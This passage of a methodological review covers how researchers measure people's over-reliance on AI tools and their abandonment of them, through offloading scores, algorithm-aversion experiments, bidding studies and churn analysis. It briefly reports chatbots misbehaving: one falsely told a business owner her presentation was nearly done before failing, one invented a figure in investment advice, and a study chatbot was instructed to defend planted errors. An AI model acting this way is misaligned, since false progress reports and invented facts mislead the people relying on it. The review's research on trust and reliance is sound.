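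The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose a programmer takes 20 steps, four of them with AI, and each of those four would have taken five steps by hand. Without AI, the workflow would have had 16 + (4 × 5) = 36 steps, so the score is (36 − 20) / 36, or 0.44.

The result depends heavily on the imagined steps. In one published example, a participant accepted the AI's changes to make an app fit a phone screen, and the model replaced this step with nine, including running the project's tests and saving the change with a descriptive note. The participant might have done those two steps separately or not at all. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate five such replacements from their own work. Participants found over 60% of them reasonable and rejected 15%.

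The main test of the score was a study of 40 freelance programmers, who each built one of four small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, at 0.152 compared with 0.052, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072).

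That is reasonable support for the score, but weak evidence that it is better than counting code, because the p-values fall on either side of 0.05. The score also falls when people do more work themselves. If the programmer in the example spent another 20 steps testing by hand, the score would drop from 0.44 to 16/56, or 0.29, even though they had delegated the same work. The four-hour group took more steps without AI (157 on average, against 132) and about as many with it (18 against 17), so the extra steps without AI may explain part of the gap.

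A high score does not in itself mean over-reliance, so researchers also have to choose an outcome that matters and measure it. Padmakumar and colleagues chose understanding, because programmers who don't understand their code will struggle to maintain it. Participants answered ten questions about how their application worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code.

The score correlated very weakly with recall of the system (−0.145), as did the best of the simpler measures (−0.101). With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.145 runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the study does not show that either measure predicts understanding, or that one predicts it better than the other.

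The correlation was weak partly because 11 participants relied on AI moderately or heavily and still understood their code well. Five of them had used it to build features they didn't know how to build themselves, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange. Among participants with high scores and poor recall, four of seven said they could have done the task alone but used AI out of habit or to save time. Some of those interviewed later did not know their own application had certain features.

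Without the 11, the correlation strengthens to −0.440. But Padmakumar and colleagues picked them out because they did not fit the trend, and removing such people always makes a trend look stronger. The contrast between learning from the AI and saving time with it is a plausible explanation that a new study could test. A single session cannot show whether heavy offloading erodes skill over months.

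### Inferring over-reliance from behaviour

If people who accept errors also scroll, type and paste differently, software might detect over-reliance without knowing which outputs were wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 77 people recruited from two universities. The participants worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it.

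Participants had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked items by their importance for survival in a desert or on the moon, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the ranking, the over-reliance score was how much further a person's answer was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it, rescaled so that the lowest result in the sample was 0 and the highest was 1. For the other two tasks, it was the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's work. A summary with four of the article's 11 planted errors would score 4/11, or 0.36.

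The researchers cut each person's activity log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network compressed each window into 64 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted windows with similar numbers into 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 clusters in which over-reliance scores were similar in the data used to form the cluster and in separate test data. In 18 of these, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data.

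| Task | Behaviour linked to high scores | Behaviour linked to low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Reading the task first; pasting one to three times a minute and sometimes editing the result |
| Article summary | Scrolling quickly to a prominent place and copying or pasting a long passage | Reading the article first; making small edits at precise points |
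| Survival ranking | Returning to the chatbot for each item; pausing, then questioning the chatbot | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking the items independently |

Questioning the chatbot was linked to high scores, so follow-up questions may not be a reliable sign of checking. Some participants doubted an answer, discussed it with the chatbot and were persuaded to accept it. This pattern came from only nine people, and the chatbot had instructions to stand by its errors, which an ordinary chatbot might have corrected.

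The link with pasting is partly built into the scoring. When a chatbot's text is full of planted errors, people who paste more of it will have more errors in their work, however carefully they choose. Someone who ignores the chatbot and writes the summary alone scores zero without detecting any errors. With an accurate chatbot, frequent pasting could be efficient. A better test would count the errors each person saw and calculate the share they accepted.

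Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model. They had between 60 and 70 usable logs per task, and windows that start one second apart contain almost the same behaviour, so thousands of windows still represent only a few dozen people. Every window is also labelled with the person's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful reading counts as over-reliant if the person later pastes in several errors. Time pressure or low motivation could produce the same patterns, and most of the patterns appeared in only one task.

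### Using the measures on real conversations

A company's chat logs contain the prompts and replies, but usually not the document the user later produced or the search they ran in another window. Most of these measures therefore need data from outside the conversation, and each has to be checked separately.

| Measure | What researchers must record | What they should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | The AI's output and the final text | How similar the work of people who never saw the output is |
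| Claim acceptance | The same texts, with each claim marked true or false | Whether independent experts agree on the claims and their truth |
| Checking behaviour | Source openings, searches and tests, including those outside the chat | Whether people who check more catch more errors of that type |
| Delayed outcomes | The user's goal and a later follow-up | How similar people fare without AI |
| Offloading score | Screen activity throughout the task | Whether the imagined steps match those of real people working without AI |
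| Behavioural patterns | Timed logs of clicks, scrolling and pasting | Whether the patterns predict error acceptance in new people and new tasks |

A trial with planted errors is the natural first check for the last of these. A measure that works there may still fail on ordinary errors, so experts should then review a random sample of real conversations, including ones the measure did not flag.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested whether language models can detect signs of emotional over-reliance in real conversations with companion chatbots. Five people labelled the signs in 114 conversations, and the models matched their labels satisfactorily for 12 of 14 behaviours in at least one configuration. Choosing the best configuration afterwards makes the models look more accurate than they are. Agreement with the labels also does not show that the behaviour harmed anyone. At least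 one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations but in only 10% of the users' messages, so the measured rate depends heavily on which is counted.

If accepted errors are rare, even a well-validated detector can give more false flags than true ones. Suppose 2% of conversations involve a person accepting an error, and the detector flags 80% of those conversations and 10% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it will flag 160 of the 200 with an accepted error and 980 of the 9,800 without one. Only 14% of its flags will be right, which makes them a poor basis for interrupting individual users.

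Researchers could still use the same detector to estimate how common the problem is. It flags 11.4% of all conversations. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 80% detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (11.4 − 10) / (80 − 10), or the correct 2%. But the estimate depends on knowing those error rates accurately. If the detector really flagged 11% of harmless conversations and the researchers still assumed 10%, they would estimate 3.4%.

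## Measuring abandonment within an experiment

The measures so far mostly describe what people do with an AI system's output once they have it, but people can also stop asking for it. An experiment can detect this only if participants can choose to work without the tool. Most of the trials described above could not detect it because they showed the output on every task.

### From one rejection to opting out

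People can withdraw from a tool by degrees, and a trial needs different features to detect each one.

| What the person does | What the trial must allow | What researchers must record |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects one piece of advice | Giving an answer that differs from the AI's | The advice, the final answer and preferably a first answer |
| Does not consult the tool on one task | Completing a task without seeing the output | Whether the person opened the tool on each task |
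| Stops consulting it | Several further tasks with the tool still available | The order and time of every consultation |
| Opts out for the rest of the session | Switching the tool off, or making a binding choice to work without it | When the person opted out and what they had seen by then |

Researchers should also record who leaves the study. If people who dislike the tool quit the study instead of switching the tool off, researchers will undercount abandonment.

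People can reject one recommendation after another and still want to see the next, so rejecting advice is not the same as abandoning the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the general public with a sample from the United States Military Academy, labels every rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion", and reports a rate of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the academy. Both figures measure under-reliance on single decisions. The paper suggests that future studies let people dismiss recommendations, which would come closer to measuring aversion to the algorithm itself.

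It is harder to tell when someone has stopped consulting a tool. Suppose a participant has 40 tasks, consults the AI on the first nine, sees it make an error on the tenth, works alone on the next three and then opens it again. If the session had ended after task 13, this person would have appeared to have abandoned the tool. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how many tasks without a consultation count as stopping, and leave enough tasks after the error for people to return. Giving participants an off switch avoids this ambiguity, but misses people who stop using the tool without switching it off.

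### Choosing between a model and a person

The best-known experiments on this question used a single binding choice. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, 361 people predicted the percentile rank of real business students within their class from details such as test scores and work experience. The model used the same details.

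The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback. A third group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

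A larger study used the same four groups but a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. It had ten practice forecasts, and the choice of whether to use the model applied to one paid forecast. Two re-analyses of the published data report how many people chose the model, *An example data analysis* for the student task and *Reproducing the original findings* for the airline task.

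| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model, student task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform cut the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the student task and 14 in the airline task. Seeing their own errors did not make participants less likely to choose their own forecasts. Yet the model forecast better than participants in both tasks. In the airline task, participants' average error was about twice the model's. In the student task, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

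It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that it would be within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but the true rate, inferred from the bonuses, was about 18%. Participants' own rate was only about 14%, however, so the model's disappointing accuracy gave them no reason to prefer their own forecasts. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated, on average, a rate of 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, yet 77% of them chose their own forecasts.

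One objection is that 15 forecasts gave these participants little evidence about what they would be paid for. At those true rates, a typical participant would have seen the model come within five percentiles two or three times and their own forecasts do so about twice. Dietvorst and colleagues partly answer this with another study that paid some participants according to their average error, which made the model's advantage easier to see. The aversion persisted. It also persisted when participants chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

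These experiments measure something close to abandonment but not identical to it. Participants had watched the model but never depended on it, so many of them were declining to adopt a tool after a demonstration. They also had to choose either the model or the human for all the paid forecasts, whereas most software lets people consult it on some tasks and overrule it on others.

### Keeping an algorithm that people can adjust

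Many more people chose to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts than when the choice was all-or-nothing. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 people that a model's forecasts of school pupils' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people who had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a second study, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, and about 70% chose one they could, whether the limit was ten percentiles, five or two.

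Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with 280 people who forecast bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model worked made no significant difference (64% with the charts and 60% without). Each person chose only once, and those who declined the model made all 20 forecasts without seeing its output, so the study could not show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

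The third study in the 2016 paper comes closest to measuring abandonment, because all 818 participants had to use the model before deciding whether to keep it. Half had to accept its first ten forecasts unchanged, and the others could adjust them. All participants then learned their average error and chose whether to make ten more forecasts by using the model alone, using their own judgement alone or adjusting the model's forecasts. Only 11% to 19% in each condition abandoned the model by choosing their own judgement alone.

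That is far below the 77% who chose their own forecasts after seeing both sets in the 2015 student task. The comparison is loose because participants in the later study knew the model's average error from the start and received feedback only on their overall performance. But the options participants were given clearly affected the result. Of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round, only 12% chose to do so again. If working alone had been the only alternative, a researcher could not have known that most of the others wanted to keep using the model and adjust its forecasts.

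Adjusting a forecast is not necessarily a sign of aversion either. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people forecast more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. But people who are free to adjust a good model's forecasts often make them worse. In the 2016 study, those who chose to adjust by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9 percentiles in the second round, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who worked alone. People chose these methods themselves, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each one.

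### Algorithm appreciation and reliance after failures

People do not generally start out averse to algorithms. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the same preference in several tasks. In one, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice and could revise their estimate. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the stated source was the algorithm and 0.30 when it was people.

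Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. 88% of participants chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. People who choose a human over an algorithm may therefore be partly favoring their own judgment, so researchers should report whether participants chose between the AI and themselves or between the AI and someone else.

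The 66% is also well above the 54% who chose the model in the equivalent group of the 2015 airline study, even though the task, payment rule and choice were the same. The difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers who want to know how errors affect use therefore need their own group that sees no errors, rather than a starting rate from an earlier experiment.

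People do not always become averse to a system after it makes an error. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred the arguments of an expert system, an early kind of AI program, after seeing it err. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Without a benchmark, neither result shows over-reliance.

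### Willingness to pay

A yes-or-no choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who barely wants to use the AI and someone who would hate to lose it both count as users. Researchers can distinguish them by asking how much each would pay to use the AI on the next task.

People have an obvious reason to understate this if they must pay whatever they bid. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure removes that reason by drawing the price at random:

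1. The participant bids the most they would pay.
2. A computer draws a price.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and uses the tool.
4. If the bid is lower, they pay nothing and do not use it.

Suppose the chance to use a tool is worth 30 cents to someone, and every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely. An honest bid of 30 cents brings an average gain of 9 cents. Raising the bid to 40 cents changes the result only when the price is between 30 and 40 cents, and then the person pays more than the tool is worth to them. If they lower it to 20 cents, they miss the gain they would have made at prices between 20 and 30 cents. Either change reduces the average gain to 8 cents.

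By the same arithmetic, a bid that is wrong by a third costs participants only one cent on average, so they have little financial reason to think hard about the exact figure. They also need to understand the procedure, which usually takes a tutorial.

A participant who bids zero opts out of that task, and one who bids zero on every remaining task has in effect abandoned the tool. The average bid does not show how many participants did this. If it falls from 30 cents to 20, everyone may value the tool a little less, or a third of the participants may have given up on it.

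### Bids after one, three and five errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. In each of ten initial demonstrations, participants saw a sketch and another person's prompt, guessed whether the tool would draw the diagram correctly and then saw the result. The tool made one, three or five errors across the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its performance.

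Next, participants saw new sketches and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they would write themselves. A correct diagram earned $0.50. Everyone had the same amount of money to bid with. Participants didn't learn how their own prompts had done until the end, so later bids could not reflect new successes or failures.

The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028), which can detect only a decrease. In a two-sided test, the second drop would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

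Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems unpredictable. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). The estimated gap of about one cent has a standard error of about one cent, so a gap of five cents, the size the researchers had judged meaningful, is unlikely. Errors on easy tasks did lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful AI is to them (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones.

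### Why low bids need not be under-reliance

The success rate in the demonstrations gives each attempt an expected value. If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt that pays $0.50 for success is worth 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 on average.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Expected value of an attempt | Mean bid | Bid as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
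| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

All three groups bid less than the expected value, which may reflect under-reliance but has other possible explanations. The expected values assume that participants' own prompts would work as well as the ones they had watched, and participants may have doubted this. Anthis and colleagues allowed for this doubt by including "I don't think I could figure out the prompt" in one of the possible answers about each task's difficulty. Writing a prompt also takes effort, and some people will pay less than the average value of a gamble because they dislike the risk of losing money.

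Between one error and five, the mean bid also fell less than the expected value, by 6 cents compared with 20. If people had overreacted to each additional error, the mean bid would have fallen more than the expected value. The modest reaction may just mean that people arrived with opinions about AI that ten demonstrations only partly changed.

Sensible behaviour could produce all three bids. Suppose a participant initially expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as the ten demonstrations. They think two in three of their prompts would be good enough, and they would want 3 cents for the effort of writing one. After one error, they still expect the tool to succeed 90% of the time with a good prompt, so an attempt is worth 0.9 × 2/3 × 50 − 3 = 27 cents to them. After three errors, they expect 80% and should bid about 24 cents, and after five, they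 expect 70% and should bid about 20 cents.

These assumptions were chosen to fit the bids, and the bids alone cannot distinguish them from others that fit equally well. For example, participants who bid near the middle of the permitted range without thinking carefully would also produce averages close to 25 cents that changed little with the number of errors.

Further measurements could help separate aversion to AI from other reasons for low bids. Researchers could ask participants to bid on attempts that use a ready-made prompt, which would remove the effort of writing one and participants' doubt about their own prompts. Bids on a plain lottery with a 90% chance of $0.50 would show how much risk lowers bids. Asking participants to estimate the tool's chance of success would show what they had learned from the demonstrations. If they still bid less for the tool than for a lottery with the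 same odds, that would be much better evidence of aversion to AI.

Bids also depend on what participants could earn without the tool. Participants in this experiment could earn the reward only by using the tool, whereas those in the 2015 experiments could earn money from their own forecasts. A person might pay 20 cents for the tool if they would otherwise earn nothing, but refuse it for free if they could do the task better alone.

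### Isolating the reaction to a first error

None of these experiments shows how much a first error changes use. Participants in the 2015 studies saw a series of imperfect forecasts. Everyone in the diagram experiment saw at least one error, so the first error may have lowered bids a lot before later errors lowered them a little. Adding a group that saw ten successes would have tested this.

Freel and colleagues isolated a single error, but measured trust instead of use. They asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators while an AI classified 14 images. The AI either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The error was either severe or minor. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Freel and colleagues conclude that timing and severity both affect trust, and that the order of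 outputs can sway people, especially in low-risk settings. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. When the error came on the last image, there was also no later task to test whether people would stop using the AI.

A trial that measures use would let participants decide on each task whether to open the AI, and would insert one error at a randomly chosen consultation. The error is tied to a consultation instead of a task because someone who does not open the AI on task 10 cannot see an error planted there. The comparison group would receive a correct output at the same consultation. Some people in both groups will stop using the AI for other reasons, such as boredom or growing confidence in their own work. If 20% stop after the error and 12% stop after the correct output, the error accounts for eight of the 20 percentage points.

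Each person can have only one first error, so adding tasks does not add evidence about it. A trial needs about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between abandonment rates of 12% and 20%. Even with that many people, a session of about an hour can't show whether someone who stopped using the tool would open it again the next day. Measuring that requires records of everyday use.

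## Measuring abandonment in everyday use

Outside an experiment, people who give up on an AI tool usually stop appearing in its usage records without saying that they have quit. Researchers have to decide how long a gap in use must last before it counts as abandonment, and consider what else could explain it.

### When silence counts as stopping

A week without use is stronger evidence of quitting for someone who opened a tool every day than for someone who opened it once a month. Researchers can base the cut-off for abandonment on how long people usually go between uses. If 95% of the gaps that ended in a return lasted less than 30 days, a 30-day rule would misclassify only 5% of them as quitting. But frequent users supply most of the gaps, so the rule may work for them and still misclassify many occasional users. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with a longer cut-off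 or a separate one for each type of user.

Abandonment is also hard to judge near the end of the records. If they end on 31 August, someone who last used the tool on 20 August has been inactive for only 11 days and may still return. Counting such people as quitters would make abandonment appear to surge in the final month.

A period without use is evidence that someone has stopped using a tool only if they had opportunities to use it. Suppose a doctor uses an AI scribe in 40 of 50 consultations in January, takes leave in February and uses it in none of 48 consultations in March. Going by calendar time, the doctor stopped at the end of January, but the evidence of stopping begins only in March because there were no consultations in February. Expired licences, university holidays and system failures leave similar gaps.

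People may also switch to a rival tool. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, describe a salesman who switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT, his usual chatbot, got stuck on a problem. DeepSeek solved it immediately. If he had never gone back, ChatGPT's records would have shown a lost user, even though he still used AI. One company's records can therefore show that people have abandoned its product, but not whether they have abandoned AI in general.

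Sometimes people stop using a tool because it has met their need, as with the doctors who had learned the main message of a prescribing aid. A scientist who has finished a literature review may not need a search tool for months. Researchers can rarely tell from usage records whether people stopped for this reason or because they were disappointed, so they need to ask a sample of those who stopped.

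### Churn, return, reduced use and intention

Studies of everyday use report several measures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Churn rate | The share of users who stop, usually within a set period | People who come back later |
| Return rate | The share of users who come back after a first visit | Whether they stay after that |
| Reduced use | A fall in how often or how intensively people use the tool | Whether they have lost interest, need it less or use it more efficiently |
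| Intention to stop | What people say they plan to do | What they then do |

The definition of abandonment affects who is counted as having left. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed records from the two tools in Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations. The researchers define churn as the share of users who make no further query. However, 50.5% of ScholarQA users and 42.1% of PaperFinder users went back to earlier results. Someone who keeps consulting an old report without asking anything new counts as having churned, even though they are still using the tool.

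The researchers also divide activity into sessions, starting a new one after 45 minutes of inactivity. If a study counts each new session as a return, it will count a scientist who reads a report for an hour and then asks another question as returning, even though the scientist never left. Researchers who want to know whether people come back another day should define a return as activity on a later day.

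Reduced use is just as ambiguous, because people may click less without losing interest in a tool. Between a user's first and fourth PaperFinder queries, the rate of clicking through to papers fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to people learning to get what they needed from the list of papers. Over the same number of queries, ScholarQA users became 27% more likely to open the evidence behind a claim.

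### Survival analysis

Survival analysis estimates how long it takes for an event to happen, even when researchers cannot follow everyone until it does. It suits studies of abandonment because people start using a tool at different times and some leave the study while still using it.

Suppose 100 people start using an AI tool and agree to share their usage records. Twenty of them stop using it in week 1. Eight of the remaining 80 stop in week 2, and then 12 others leave the study. Six of the 60 people still under observation stop in week 3.

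| Week | Users at the start | Stopped using the tool | Then left the study | Continued that week | Estimated share still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 90% | 72% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 90% | 64.8% |

The last column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It multiplies together the shares of people who continued in each week:

(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 8/80) × (1 − 6/60) = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648

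The 12 people who left the study count as users for the two weeks researchers could observe them and are excluded from the calculation after that, because leaving the study is attrition, not abandonment of the AI system. The share of people still using the system would be 66% if all 12 were counted as continuing users and 54% if all were counted as quitters.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the 12 people who left the study stopped using the tool at the same rate as those who stayed. In week 3 that rate was 10%, so about 1.2 of the 12 would have stopped, which lowers the 66% to 64.8%. That assumption is reasonable only if leaving the study is unrelated to quitting the tool. Someone who has tired of the tool may also tire of the study, and then the estimate is too high. If half of the 12 had stopped in week 3, the true figure would be 60%. The estimate can also be too low, for example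 if the heaviest users leave the study because they are too busy to fill in questionnaires.

Researchers cannot prove that the assumption holds, but they can look for signs that it fails. If the leavers' use had been falling in the days before they left, they were probably more likely than others to quit. Reporting both extremes also helps. Here they are 12 percentage points apart because 12% of the group left the study, and they would be 40 points apart if 40% had left. Even if the assumption is true, the usual margin of error remains. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 74%.

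In the example, the weekly rate of stopping fell from 20% to 10%. This could happen even if nobody came to like the tool more, because the people most likely to quit may have left first. The basic method treats stopping as final. A person who stops in week 1 and comes back in week 3 still counts as having stopped, so researchers who expect many returns should analyse them separately. Haddad and colleagues did this for Asta with a Kaplan–Meier curve in which the event was a user's return. Users who took an action on their first visit, such as clicking a link, came back sooner than those who took none.

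### Errors and delays in the Asta records

Haddad and colleagues found that 10% of first-time users who encountered an error returned, compared with 53% of those whose first experience was successful. The records cover February to August 2025 and contain about 259,000 queries from people who had agreed to share their data.

The errors may not have caused the gap of 43 percentage points, because users were not randomly assigned to see them. Unusual or badly formed queries may be more likely to fail, and the people who write them may have needs that Asta could not meet anyway. If many errors happened near the end of the records, the affected users also had less time to return. A better comparison would use a system failure that affected every query for a few hours. Researchers could compare people who first arrived during the failure with people who first arrived at the same time of day a week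 earlier, and give both groups the same number of days to come back.

The definition of an error also limits the conclusion. Haddad and colleagues call these errors catastrophic, which suggests obvious failures rather than false statements that a new user might overlook. Answer quality was much more weakly associated with whether users returned. When a language model judged a ScholarQA report to be high quality, 62.3% of users returned, compared with 54.7% when it judged the report to be low quality. Users may leave a tool that visibly breaks sooner than one that gives them poor answers. Researchers who study over-reliance therefore have a reason not to treat continued use as a sign that a tool's answers are good.

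Waiting time mattered less than outright failure. PaperFinder typically responded in about half a minute and ScholarQA in about two minutes. ScholarQA's churn stayed close to 11% as long as responses took less than five minutes. PaperFinder's churn rose by 10% in relative terms (for example, from 11% to about 12%) when a response took more than a minute. Haddad and colleagues suggest that people expect PaperFinder to behave like an ordinary search engine but will wait longer for a written report. That is plausible, but a complicated request may both take longer to process and get a worse answer, so the wait itself may not have caused the extra churn.

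The 11% churn is much lower than the 47% of first-time users who did not come back even after a successful start, probably because the researchers calculated churn across all queries. Frequent users contribute far more queries than people who tried the tool once. Suppose five people each make one query and five others each make 17 before stopping. Ten of the 90 queries are someone's last, so churn per query is 11%, although half of the users left after a single query.

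Haddad and colleagues report other figures that cannot all describe the same set of users. They report that about 40% of users made at least two queries and fewer than 10% made ten or more, but also that repeat users outnumber single-query users by two to one and that more than half of the repeat users made over 15 queries. Outsiders can't resolve the conflict because the researchers removed user identifiers from the published data to protect privacy. The contrast between 10% and 53% is large enough to take seriously, but it needs confirmation from another tool.

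### Being offered a tool and using it

A field experiment can give a random group of people access to a tool and follow what they do at work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 7,137 office workers in 66 firms. For six months, randomly selected workers had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to software for email, meetings and writing. Of the workers with access, 80% used it. In the second half of the experiment, those users spent about two fewer hours a week on email.

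The average saving across everyone who had access was smaller, at about 1.4 hours a week, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the updated paper. That is a cut of 12%, compared with 17% for users. This average is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone offered Copilot, including people who never opened it or gave it up, with everyone not offered it. Counting those people keeps the comparison between randomly assigned groups, and employers can use the result to estimate what to expect from buying licences for similar staff.

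Comparing users with non-users would be as misleading here as in a trial where consulting the AI is optional. Instead, researchers can divide the effect of the offer by how much the offer raised the share of people using the tool. If 80% of the workers offered Copilot used it and nobody else did, the effect on users would be 1.4 / 0.8, or 1.75 hours. The published estimate of two hours implies a difference in use of about 70 percentage points rather than 80. Some workers in the comparison group may have obtained Copilot anyway, and rounding may explain part of the gap.

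This calculation assumes that the offer saved no time for people who didn't count as users, so the result depends on who counts as a user. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, the offer saved 1.3 hours a week, close to the later figure, but the estimated saving for people who used Copilot regularly was 3.6 hours. This implies that only about 36% of the workers with access were regular users. Dividing by 36% attributes the whole saving to them, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

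Abandonment can make a tool look better if researchers report only its effect on current users. Suppose researchers offer a tool to 100 workers and 80 use it. Half of the users save one hour a week and half save three, so the average saving is two hours per user and 1.6 hours per worker offered the tool. If the 40 who save one hour then stop using it, the average rises to three hours per remaining user but falls to 1.2 hours per worker offered the tool.

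The 80% does not show how many people gave Copilot up, or how many used it in a typical week. The share of people using it each week would not show how many gave it up either. If 60% of workers use a tool in any given week, they may be the same people each time, or every worker may use it three weeks out of five. New users may also be replacing people who have quit. Researchers have to follow individuals from week to week to distinguish these cases.

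An average can also hide differences between firms. Each firm in the experiment chose which workers took part, and some had more than 500 participants while one had 68. If 90% of workers used a tool at a firm with 500 participants and 20% did at a firm with 68, the combined rate would be 82%. Such a gap may reflect training, technical restrictions or management more than the workers' opinion of the tool. In the British survey, for example, former users of AI scribes most often cited lack of support from their practice as the reason they stopped.

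### People who keep using AI after serious errors

Beacock and colleagues interviewed people who kept using AI even after serious errors. In 2025, the researchers visited 51 participants in homes and offices in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot. She felt it had helped her fulfil more of her potential and credited it with helping her escape a religious cult.

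A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Beacock and colleagues argue that such people weigh errors against gains in agency, by which they mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Participants said that AI helped them do tasks, organise their thoughts, manage their emotions, deal with other people and, less often, navigate complicated institutions. The researchers acknowledge that some of these perceived gains may be illusory, and several participants kept using AI despite worrying that it was weakening their abilities. Four of the researchers work at Google, which funded the study.

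These interviews and the Asta records cover different people at different stages of use, which may explain why they seem to conflict. A first-time Asta user who met an error had no earlier benefits to weigh against it, while the business owner had many. Laboratory experiments mostly measure responses to errors within a single session, so they also leave little time for such benefits to build up.

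Selection could produce the same contrast, because Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad error. If 100 people had encountered such an error and 70 had quit, the 30 left to interview would all describe carrying on. The interviews can therefore explain why some people stay, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

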